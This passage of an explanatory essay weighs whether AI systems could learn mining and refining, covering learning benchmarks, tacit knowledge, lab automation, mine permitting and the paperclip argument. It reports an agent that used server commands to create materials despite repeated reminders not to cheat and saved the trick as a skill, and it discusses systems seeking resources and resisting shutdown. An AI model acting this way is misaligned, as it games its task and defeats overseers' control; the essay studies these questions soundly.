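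Finding the diamond was the hardest step. Assuming Dreamer 4 needed an iron pickaxe each time, it got a diamond in only about one in 40 of the games in which it had one. Tool recipes are the same in every world, but diamonds are in different places and the player can't see them from the surface. In this respect, finding them is like prospecting. The one-hour limit may also have ended some searches early.

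### When the rewards leave out a step

*Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) tests reinforcement learning on building a factory. The test environment, also called Factoriax, is a simplified imitation of Factorio, a game in which players mine ore and build machines that turn it into increasingly complex goods. The agent, the system that takes the actions, has 2,000 steps to build a rocket from 100 hulls and 100 engine units. Making that many parts by hand takes too long, so the agent has to build a production line.

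The agents received a reward for each of 25 achievements, such as collecting ore, placing a mining machine and making a hull, but no reward for connecting the whole production line correctly. Over ten training runs of 10 billion steps each, or about 5 million games per run, they averaged 17.7 achievements. They stopped improving after about 1.5 billion steps, and none completed the rocket. They made machines and placed them on the map, but not in an arrangement that worked.

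A program with a fixed, handwritten strategy built the rocket on all 16 maps the researchers tried. For this task, explicit programming clearly worked better than learning from scratch.

One likely reason is that agents almost never find a working layout by chance. Suppose a production line needs 15 correct placements, and an agent acting at random gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would build the line about once in 10¹⁵ games, so 5 million games would give it no example to learn from. Rewarding each correct connection would help, but the researchers would then be supplying more of the method themselves.

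A different learning system might still be able to plan the layout. This agent's neural network was very small, with two layers of 256 units, and the agent could see details only of the machine directly in front of it. It also started with no information about factories, whereas a language model may have been trained on thousands of pages about them.

### From a simulator to a flotation plant

To use reinforcement learning on a flotation tank, engineers could replace the image from Minecraft with readings of pH, air flow, froth depth and feed grade. The actions would be small changes to the air, lime and froth depth. The reward could be recovery, with a deduction whenever the concentrate fell below 25 per cent copper. For a grinding mill, the actions might be changes to the feed rate and water, and the reward might be the tonnes ground to the right size.

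Getting enough practice is difficult. If the controller changes its settings every ten minutes, because the tank needs time to respond, it makes about 52,600 decisions a year. At that rate, the 100 million steps that DreamerV3 used would take about 1,900 years.

Mistakes also cost money. A plant that treats 2,000 tonnes of ore an hour, containing 0.6 per cent copper, takes in 12 tonnes of copper an hour. If a bad setting lowers recovery from 90 to 80 per cent for an hour, the plant loses 1.2 tonnes of copper, worth $12,000 at $10,000 a tonne. Feeding too much ore into a grinding mill can overload it and stop production while the crew clears it.

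Engineers would therefore do most of the training in a simulator, a program that calculates how the tank or mill responds. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 in the same game it had trained in. Dreamer 4 is a closer parallel to a plant controller because it trained in a learned imitation of Minecraft and then had to play the real game. The imitation kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds and sometimes changed the items the player was carrying.

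Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's errors worse, because it favours settings whose recovery the simulator overestimates. Suppose 100 different settings would all give an actual recovery of 90 per cent, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The setting that looks best will typically have an estimated recovery of about 92.5 per cent. With 10,000 settings, the highest estimate would typically be almost 94 per cent, but the plant would still recover only 90 per cent in either case.

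The ore can also change after engineers build the simulator. If they fitted it to ore with little pyrite, a controller may learn to blow in more air whenever recovery falls. On pyrite-rich ore, the same action could float more pyrite and push the concentrate below the grade the smelter accepts.

One remedy is to train the controller in many versions of the simulator, with harder and softer ore, more and less pyrite, and faulty sensors. This prepares it only for the differences the engineers thought to include.

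Another is to keep the controller close to what people have already done. Dreamer 4's training penalised the actor for departing too far from its imitation of the contractors, which kept its practice near situations in the recordings. A plant could similarly limit a controller to settings that its operators have used. But the controller would then be less likely to discover better settings that no operator has tried, and finding such settings is one of the main reasons to use reinforcement learning.

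Engineers could also train the simulator on the plant's own records, as Dreamer 4 did with Minecraft recordings. However, a plant's database may leave out the reason for an operator's action, whereas a Minecraft recording shows almost everything the player could see. A simulator trained on such plant records could therefore treat added lime as a cause of low recovery, the same mistake a language model could make from shift reports.

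A good score in a simulator can justify a trial in the plant but can't replace one. Because ore changes from week to week, a fair trial would alternate between the new controller and the usual one, perhaps day by day. If daily recovery has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting a gain of 1 point with 80 per cent reliability takes about 63 days on each controller, or four months in all. Throughout the trial, ordinary programs would still need to block unsafe actions, such as feeding a mill that is already full.

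### Learning with fixed parameters

Users of a finished language model usually can't wait for it to be retrained each time it makes a mistake, but the model can still use earlier results while they are in its context. When the context gets too long, the program running the model can have it summarise the older part. This step, called compaction, loses some detail. To keep information for longer, the model can write notes or small programs to files.

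*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's parameters, context and stored files to the levels of a computer's memory. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, compaction changes the context, and the model itself can revise the stored files. The paper's system leaves the parameters fixed and improves only what is outside them.

*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) tests whether language models can build factories in the full game of Factorio. The models played by writing short Python programs. After each program ran, its output and any error messages went into the model's context, and the model wrote the next program. The context held the last 32 steps in full and a summary of everything earlier.

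The researchers wrote 10 commands for the models to observe the game and 13 to act in it, a description of every command, and a guide with examples of common patterns. One command returns the position of the nearest iron ore, so the models did not have to explore to find it. Another works out a route for a belt or pipe between two machines. The models still had to decide what to build, where to put it and how to fix it when it failed.

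In the main test, each model had to build 24 different factories. The simplest mined iron ore with at most two machines, and the hardest needed almost 100. Others smelted metal or refined oil. The models started with all the parts they needed and had 128 steps per attempt. To succeed, a factory usually had to make at least 16 items in a minute without the model's intervention.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six models in the March 2025 preprint, completing seven of the 24 tasks. It succeeded in 21.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 16.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 5.2 per cent for the weakest model. The models often put machines too close together or left no room for belts. When a factory didn't work, they tended to check each machine separately and miss mistakes in the layout.

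The models learned something from error messages. Even in successful attempts, 56 per cent of the steps produced an error that the model then recovered from. But in one run, GPT-4o used the same command wrongly 78 times in a row and got the same error message each time, even though the information it needed was in its context.

In September 2025, the developers of the Factorio Learning Environment repeated the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. For the first time, models completed some tasks in the harder half of the list. The developers counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so the results aren't comparable with the 21.9 per cent. Under that rule, a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 57 per cent chance of solving the task.

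In one run, a model had to make iron gear wheels. It built a steam engine, two mining drills, two furnaces and an assembling machine. It then tried to connect the furnaces to the assembling machine with belts, but storage chests were in the way. It removed two chests, got another error, found a third chest at the other end and removed that too. The belts then connected and the factory reached its target.

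Many of the successes on complex tasks were only partly automatic because the models carried materials between machines by hand or filled chests in advance. Each gear wheel needs two iron plates, so a chest with 32 plates is enough to make 16 gear wheels in the one-minute test, even if no drill or furnace is running. Production would then stop when the plates ran out, as it would in a real refinery that relied on a stockpile. The developers note that higher targets would make these manual methods impractical.

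The errors also changed. Claude Opus 4.1 never wrote invalid code, but 23 per cent of its steps still failed, nearly always because it was wrong about the state of the game. Few models saved their solutions as reusable functions, although the environment allowed it, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did so regularly. Most models therefore had to solve similar problems again from the basic commands.

A longer run from August 2026 suggests that progress has continued. Karten and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 play for seven days, using a system that stored notes and skills and let it assign work to copies of itself. The model researched 24 of the game's 196 technologies and was still advancing at the end. It recovered after mistakenly resetting the world, which had cut its technologies from five to one. This was a single run with a different goal and much more outside support, so it can't show how Sonnet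 5 would do on the 24 factory tasks.

Agents can also save bad methods as skills. In another of Karten and colleagues' runs, an agent found that it could use server commands to create materials inside its machines. It did so despite repeated reminders not to cheat, then saved the method as a skill. The researchers recommend checking an agent's results independently and being able to undo changes to its stored skills.

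### Practice at an unfamiliar game

Factorio is a popular game with many guides on the web, so a model's success may come partly from pretraining. Researchers can test learning from experience more directly with a task that the training text hardly covers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which players explore a wilderness using cards. Its test, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's story, in which a player can achieve up to 21 objectives. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play this part once.

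Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reports the first results. Models played the same part 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. They had the rules, a card database and a map, and Epoch encouraged them to take notes. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives one expert player had achieved.

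The models often made the same mistake throughout, going after objectives before dealing with the animals and obstacles that caused damage. In this game, damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, so their days lasted about 7.7 rounds. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets 15 rounds, while random play gets 5.3.

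The models also experimented very little, mostly keeping to a few of the 32 basic types of deck. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch estimates that the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Most of the playthroughs didn't count towards the score, so the models could have tried many types without lowering it.

Poor note-taking was only part of the problem. When Epoch gave the models a general strategy guide by an experienced player, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives and still didn't play well. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

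#### The human baseline

Epoch tested more people that summer because one expert's memory of a good game is a weak standard of comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch recruited 15 people with varying experience from the test creators' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. Players used nearly the same text interface as the models and had ten playthroughs, and their score was the better of the last two. Epoch paid them $30 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

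People willing to spend up to 60 hours on a board game may be better at it than most. Their improvement is also hard to compare with the models'. Epoch measured improvement as the difference between a person's first two and last two playthroughs, and people who know that the early games don't count may not try as hard in them. Epoch found no sign of this in the records of their play.

#### The audit

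Epoch hired an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit EBR-bench in July 2026. The auditors found the game itself well constructed, apart from a bug that Epoch later fixed. They concluded that the test might measure continual learning but was weakened by "under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up kept models from showing their full ability.

The auditors pointed out that the models could carry lessons forward only through notes and compaction summaries, and suggested switching these off to measure how much they contributed. Epoch considered this impractical because the models' contexts fill up several times in a single playthrough. Instead, it compared models that had ten playthroughs with models that had only two and had to score as high as possible straight away. In both cases the score is the better of two playthroughs, so the difference should mostly reflect the eight extra playthroughs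 of practice.

Epoch declined most of the other suggestions. The auditors had found that models filled their notes with irrelevant stories and left contradictions in them. They proposed making the models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch replied that managing notes and coping with compaction are abilities worth measuring. It also declined to give the models substantially more playthroughs. It had begun running some tests with 18 playthroughs in late July, but stopped in September because the extra ones cost much more and made little difference.

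Both positions are reasonable. Epoch's set-up shows how well a model learns with little help, which is useful for predicting what ordinary users will get. The auditors' changes would show more of what the model can do with good support, which a mining company would probably provide. Epoch accepts that its test likely doesn't measure the upper limit of the models' ability to learn.

#### Gains from practice by October 2026

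As far as Epoch could tell at the time of the audit, every model gained nothing or did worse when given ten playthroughs instead of two. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 of the 21 objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models between 2 and 3. Epoch attributes the change to better notes.

The figure of 5 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the largest result from several models and settings, and Epoch now runs each setting only about five times. But other models gained 2 to 3 objectives, so the whole effect is unlikely to be chance. These gains also contradict the title of Epoch's July report, at least for the newest models.

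Total scores rose even faster, partly because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a way to use one card to avoid much of the damage and slow travel. The best human player had found the same strategy, but earlier models had used the card without using its full power. Epoch banned the card in September so that the test would keep measuring a wider range of skills. Epoch reports that leading models now score higher on average than the median human player and occasionally match the best.

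A model could use notes in a similar way to learn about a particular flotation plant, such as which pump tends to fail or how much lime the ore from one part of the pit needs. But the ore changes, unlike the rules of Earthborne Rangers, so a note about lime could be correct when the model wrote it and wrong a month later. The auditors found that models often failed to correct contradictions in their notes.

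## From knowing a method to carrying it out

A person or a motor still has to open the lime valve, even if a language model has learned the textbook pH for a flotation tank and stores notes on which pump tends to fail. Some of the skill involved may not be in any text. A mine also needs land, permits, electricity and money, which better knowledge of chemistry doesn't provide.

### Skills that people can't put into words

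The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up his view of skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many details without attending to them, and that attending to them can spoil the skill, as when a pianist starts thinking about each finger and stumbles.

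In 2014 the economist David Autor applied this to automation and called it Polanyi's paradox. A programmer can't write rules for a task that nobody can describe. This explains much of the trouble that PROSPECTOR's builders had when they interviewed geologists.

However, Polanyi's argument is about explicit programming. Neural networks now routinely recognise faces after training on labelled photographs, without being given an explanation of how people do it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a learning system acquiring a tacit skill. It does limit what a system can learn from text, because text contains only what people have put into words.

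### The laser that nobody built from papers alone

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the best-known evidence of this limit. Harry Collins, a sociologist, studied physicists who wanted to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

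Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser using only written sources, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even then, their first attempts often failed. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't get it to run and gave up.

Some authors had left out details on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. In other cases, the builders didn't know what mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then thought insignificant. A Canadian physicist noticed that the inductance mattered only because of his earlier experience.

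Written information could also mislead. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

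People could have written most of this down once they knew it. One sentence could explain that the transformer matters, and another that banister rail is suitable. Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge as abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The TEA laser is mostly evidence about the second kind, knowledge that people had not written down. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, although the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors.

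Such gaps can last for decades when there is little personal contact. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts how physicists in Moscow claimed to measure the quality of sapphire with a precision others considered impossible. American and British laboratories couldn't reproduce the results, and the disagreement lasted through the 1980s and 1990s. Even so, the editorial calls the significance of tacit knowledge "moot".

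Copper flotation is over a century old and much better documented than the TEA laser was in 1971. A model that has read the literature would know far more about flotation than those physicists could learn about the laser from papers. But a plant can have its own equivalent of the transformer, such as a worn valve that lets in more air than its dial shows, and the operators may not realise that it matters.

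### Learning a skill from demonstrations

A robot can learn a movement that nobody has described. In the usual method, a person steers a robot arm by remote control while a program records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts a neural network to predict the recorded movement from the image, much as VPT learned to imitate Minecraft players. The simplest penalty is

loss = (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

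This penalty fails when people do the same job in different ways. Suppose an arm has to reach past a post, and half the demonstrators go 10 cm to the left and half go 10 cm to the right. If the network predicts a sideways movement of g cm, its average loss is ½(g − 10)² + ½(g + 10)², or g² + 100. The loss is lowest when g is 0, so the arm moves straight into the post.

Many newer systems avoid this with diffusion. They start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement that resembles one of the demonstrations, so the arm goes either left or right. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current general-purpose systems combine diffusion or a similar component with a model trained on images and text. Developers train these systems on pooled data from many robots. Further practice with reinforcement learning has made them more reliable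 in the settings researchers tested.

Learning from demonstrations suits some of the tacit skills in a copper plant. Video of the froth, paired with a record of each change the flotation operator makes to the air valve, provides thousands of demonstrations that the operator never has to explain. A microphone and a vibration sensor could similarly record what a driller hears when the bit meets broken ground.

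But a system can learn from a demonstration only what the sensors record. A fitter tightening a bolt can feel the thread binding, while a video of the job shows only the spanner turning. Xu and colleagues treat tasks that depend on contact and force as an unsolved problem. They call for touch sensors calibrated in newtons and rechecked as they wear.

Xu and colleagues also point out that most robotics studies measure only whether the robot completed its task. That can hide errors that matter in a laboratory or a plant. If a robot spills a little of a sample before putting it in the furnace, it has completed the task, but the assay may be wrong. They therefore distinguish between the conditions a system ordered, those its instruments measured and those that occurred. For example, a controller might set a furnace to 900 °C and read 890 °C from its sensor while the sample is at 870 °C.

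This shows that machines can acquire some unwritten skills. It is much weaker evidence that a robot could do a mine fitter's job, which involves heavy parts, dirt, poor light and faults that no demonstration has covered.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A person can also do the physical work using knowledge from a language model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this helps. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

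Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. These numbers are too small to show which group did better, since two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with a model. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

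After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices could do a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that 28 per cent could do it with a language model, with an interval from 15 to 52 per cent.

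The trial therefore makes a very large gain unlikely, but a doubling, no effect and a slight loss are all possible. There are signs of a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though it didn't complete more of the core sequence.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text does. Novices may also not know what to ask. For example, 40 per cent of those with language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

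The models also contributed to the low success rate by giving wrong answers on some tasks, despite high scores on written biology tests. They dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models might give better help, so this result from one summer is not an upper limit. It also covers only biology, and metalworking or drilling could be easier or harder to learn this way.

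### A robotic laboratory and its disputed discoveries

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses experiments, robots carry them out and the program uses the results to choose the next ones. The most disputed example is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which mixes powders, heats them and examines the product with X-rays. According to Chemistry World, A-Lab's developers claimed that it made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

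In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the 43 materials they examined was new. Their main objection concerned how the atoms were arranged. The 43 included two that A-Lab's developers had obtained with some human intervention.

A database may predict a crystal in which iron and aluminium atoms each have their own positions, but in practice the two metals may mix at random over the same positions, forming a disordered crystal. Ordering often produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, so a chemist should check for them before claiming to have made the ordered compound. Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of A-Lab's successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew. They attributed the errors to the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns, which they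 considered unreliable, and to predictions that did not account for disorder.

In *Author Correction*, A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later explained that they meant "new" to describe materials new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science." They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, leaving four as inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

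The two sides still count successes differently. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes. By that standard, A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent. The robots carried out the physical work, but the claim of discovery depended on interpreting the measurements and searching older literature, both of which the system did badly.

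People also find it hard to make the compounds that databases predict. Di Gianluca and colleagues arc-melted the ingredients of 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only three yielded new compounds with a predicted ordered structure. Ten produced disordered versions. Arc melting may not suit every compound, so a different method might have made a few more. They also cite a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family that chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15.

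#### Newer systems

A-Lab's successor makes battery materials inside a sealed box of nitrogen, because air would ruin them. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) had agents based on GPT-5 choose what the lab made. Only one of the agents' first 75 samples was both fairly pure and a good conductor, compared with four of their last 75.

Those percentages represent one sample and four samples. If the agents had learned nothing, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the last group about 18 per cent of the time. The experiment is better evidence that the equipment works than that the agents improved. People still sealed samples by hand before the X-ray measurement, and a fixed formula set the temperature for most of the designs. Each heating cycle took about 21 hours, so faster reasoning would have saved little time.

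In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had agents keep a written account of what they learned. In 18 experiments on thin films of a battery material, the agents found that the best crystals grew between 650 and 690 °C. This was a single run on one material, but it produced an instruction that another laboratory could read and test. A system like this could write down some of the practical details that the physicists Collins studied had to learn by visiting each other.

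In a larger project, GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, and the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions. A conventional program first rejected any designs that the robots couldn't carry out, and people still handled reagents and improved the procedures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the project cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40 per cent. That figure is OpenAI's own and applies to one protein.

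*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. This system, too, still needs an expert's involvement. Metallurgists could use similar systems for small flotation tests, where the samples are easy to handle and the result is a few assays. A full-sized plant would need its own trial, because air and slurry mix differently in a large tank.

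### Driverless trucks and drills

Mines have used driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, when Komatsu's trucks began work at Gabriela Mistral, a copper mine in Chile. The trucks follow roads on a digital map, using satellite positioning, and stop if their radar or laser scanners detect an obstacle. A central program assigns each truck to a shovel or dump and gives it sole use of a stretch of road to prevent collisions.

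Driverless mine trucks rely mostly on explicit programming. Engineers write the rules for giving way, keeping a distance and stopping, and the system can send ore to the crusher without any representation of why ore needs crushing. Learned models can help to recognise objects, predict travel times or detect a failing engine, but manufacturers publish few details about how much they use these models.

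Automatic drills follow an engineer's plan for the position, angle and depth of each hole. The drill moves to the position, levels itself and adjusts its thrust and rotation according to its sensors. A learned model can estimate rock hardness from the torque and drilling speed, which replaces some of the information an experienced driller gets by listening. The blasting crew can use those estimates when loading explosive.

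People still do a lot of the work around these machines. Surveyors update the map as the pit grows, and other workers grade the roads, change tyres and drill bits, and get stopped trucks moving again. Mines also make the task easier by keeping pedestrians out and controlling all other traffic, so a truck that works well there might be useless in a town.

Driving is also easier to automate than interpreting rocks. Xu and colleagues report that the Mars rover Perseverance drove about 90 per cent of 32.1 km using autonomous navigation, and they note that this is evidence about driving, not about any rock sample.

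Driverless machines fit Lovelace's description fairly well, since people supplied most of the method. But they also make it easier for a learning system to act. If a model could send instructions to the fleet's existing software, it could move ore without learning to drive.

### Time, permits, money and power

Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, reports that it takes an average of 16 years to go from discovering a deposit to production. The figure is nearly 30 years for mines that have completed feasibility studies but are not yet operating, largely because of permitting delays. Manalo reports that this is five times as long as in the 1990s.

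That comparison probably exaggerates the change. The study covers only deposits discovered from 1990 onwards, so any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must have done so less than ten years after discovery. Manalo (2024) gives a smaller increase. Mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 took 17.9 years, compared with 12.7 years for those that opened about 15 years earlier.

Estimates for individual countries vary too. S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024) puts development time at 29 years in the United States and 34 in Zambia, where KoBold is building its copper mine. S&P Global (2025) puts the American average at 19.1 years and the world average at 15.5. The two reports probably cover different sets of mines, but in both the United States is slower than most countries.

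Some of these delays come from disputes about whether a mine should exist. Native American tribes consider the site of the proposed Resolution copper mine in Arizona sacred, and a better model of the ore body wouldn't settle that dispute. Federal agencies have paused and withdrawn the mine's permits. If it opens in 2030, it will have taken 35 years.

A system that made all planning instant would therefore save only part of a project's time. If planning took a fifth of a 16-year project (an invented figure), the project would still take almost 13 years. The system might save more by finding a better deposit or avoiding a failed permit application, but other people would still decide whether to grant the permit.

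Delay also costs money. KoBold's mine will cost $2.3 billion. At 8 per cent interest, a company that had already spent all of that would pay $184 million for each year of delay. Delay costs less early in a project because most of the spending comes later, but investors still have to commit large sums long before the mine sells any copper.

The power needed for grinding is fairly easy to estimate with Bond's formula, which engineers have used since the 1950s:

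energy per tonne = 10W × (1/√P − 1/√F)

F and P are the sizes of the grains before and after grinding, in thousandths of a millimetre, and W measures the rock's hardness in kilowatt-hours per tonne. With a typical W of 14, grinding from 10 millimetres (F = 10,000) to 0.1 millimetres (P = 100) takes 140 × (0.1 − 0.01), or 12.6 kilowatt-hours per tonne. A plant that treats 2,000 tonnes an hour needs about 25 megawatts for grinding alone.

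The earlier example produced 5.4 kg of copper per tonne of ore, so each tonne of copper needs about 2,300 kilowatt-hours of grinding. Refining that tonne at a quarter of a volt takes only about 210 kilowatt-hours. Better control can cut waste, but it can't remove the need for a large power supply.

Site data are also slow to collect. If a drilling rig averages 40 metres a day, ten rigs need 125 days to drill the 50,000 metres that KoBold reported. A model can reduce the number of holes needed by choosing better places to drill, but it can't calculate the grade of rock that nobody has sampled.

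### Hiring people to do the work

A system that can't do the physical work itself could pay people or firms to do it. Mining companies already hire contractors to drill, blast, design plants and assay samples, and few of their directors could run a flotation tank. KoBold had never brought a mine into production when it started building one. OpenAI's protein experiment used a similar arrangement on a small scale. GPT-5 designed the reactions, and another company's robots and staff carried them out.

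Hiring contractors is a good answer to the objection that a program can't do physical work. It also makes the system's own lack of tacit knowledge less important, because a skilled driller already has that knowledge. The system would need only enough knowledge to choose contractors, give them clear instructions and notice when something has gone wrong.

A system that sees only reports may have difficulty noticing problems. In the 1990s, the Canadian company Bre-X claimed to have found an enormous gold deposit at Busang in Indonesia. Someone had added gold to the samples, and investors lost billions of dollars after another company drilled there and found almost no gold. Companies usually guard against this by sending duplicate samples to a second laboratory, along with some whose grade is already known. A system could order those checks, but it would still depend on someone to take the samples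 honestly.

Hiring also requires money and legal standing. A computer program can't hold a mining licence, so a person or company would have to apply for one and take responsibility for the site. Tests of agents running small businesses give some evidence of how well a system might manage money and suppliers, but a mine involves far larger sums and much longer delays.

Contractors can also ask what the work is for, refuse to do it or report it to the authorities. Hiring them doesn't remove the other limits either, since the mines that took an average of 16 years to open already had workers.

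## Whether a system that can learn mining would seek resources by itself

A system would need a reason to hire contractors to open a mine, and evidence that it can learn mining doesn't show that it would have such a reason.

### Five premises

The claim that such a system would seek resources by itself combines five premises:

- It can learn the methods, such as how to raise money or run a flotation plant.
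- It has a goal that more resources would serve.
- It recognises that they would.
- It has the means to act, such as a bank account, software tools or people who will work for it.
- Nobody stops it.

Models learn many methods from text, measurements and practice, so the objection that no machine could mine or refine without being programmed to is weak. The objection applies only to the premise about methods, so refuting it does not show that the other premises are true.

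Learning gives some support to the premise that a system would recognize resources as useful. A language model's training text has many examples of people raising money or buying land before they start on something else. A model that can list what a paperclip factory needs has already identified steel, electricity and cash as useful. Noticing in the middle of another task that more money would help, and then getting it, is a further step.

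Evidence that a system can learn mining does not show that it would seek resources by itself. A model can learn how to refine copper from a textbook without developing any tendency to acquire copper. A system's means to act depend mostly on what people connect it to and, for a mine, on permits, power and many years of waiting.

No goal is written in a language model's code, so "goal" here means a result that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change. A controller that holds a flotation tank at pH 10.8 has a goal in this sense, but resources beyond a steady supply of lime would not help it reach that goal.

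All five premises have to hold, so doubts about each one compound. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the real chances must differ greatly between a chatbot with no tools and an agent with access to a company's bank account.

### The paperclip argument

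*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises the best-known argument that resources would serve most goals, which comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2008 Omohundro argued that most highly capable autonomous systems would have strong incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and amass resources. These are instrumental goals, meaning goals sought because they help to reach other goals. In 2012 Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue the same few instrumental goals, whatever their final goals were.

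The paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It can make more paperclips with more steel, so it has a reason to acquire iron ore. If it predicts that being switched off would lead to fewer paperclips, it also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would have these reasons even if nobody had programmed it to seek ore or dislike people.

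Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the example to Bostrom, while Multicore and colleagues write that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky first mentioned it on a mailing list. They also write that many readers take it as a story about people who gave a machine a foolish instruction, whereas Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. Better instructions would prevent the accident in the popular version but might not help in Yudkowsky's.

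The example also relies on a goal with no upper limit. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a system told to make exactly one million paperclips. He argued that this might not be safe either, because the system could never be certain that it had counted correctly. Suppose the chance of a miscount is one in a million, and every recount halves it. If the system has no other goal, each recount still has some small value to it, and so does the equipment for the next one.

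Changing the goal can weaken this incentive. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, counting them afterwards can't change whether the system succeeded. If the order is for a million every year, seizing equipment to recount this year's paperclips might provoke people into interfering with next year's production. That risk is surely larger than the chance that thousands of recounts have missed a mistake. Unlimited resource-seeking therefore follows more clearly from particular kinds of goal, especially open-ended ones, than from goals in general.

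### A mathematical version

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent choose an action in each one at every step. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent values an outcome by adding up its values for the separate regions:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

A system is indifferent to a region if that region's term in its utility function stays the same whatever happens there. The model also requires a "cheap lunch", the paper's term for a course of action in a region that returns the resources it uses and yields extra. For example, making solar panels takes energy, but the panels later produce more than that.

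Suppose one region is a hill containing ore, and the agent can mine it as a cheap lunch. Every optimal plan will then take resources from the hill if

best value elsewhere using the hill's resources > best value elsewhere without them + d

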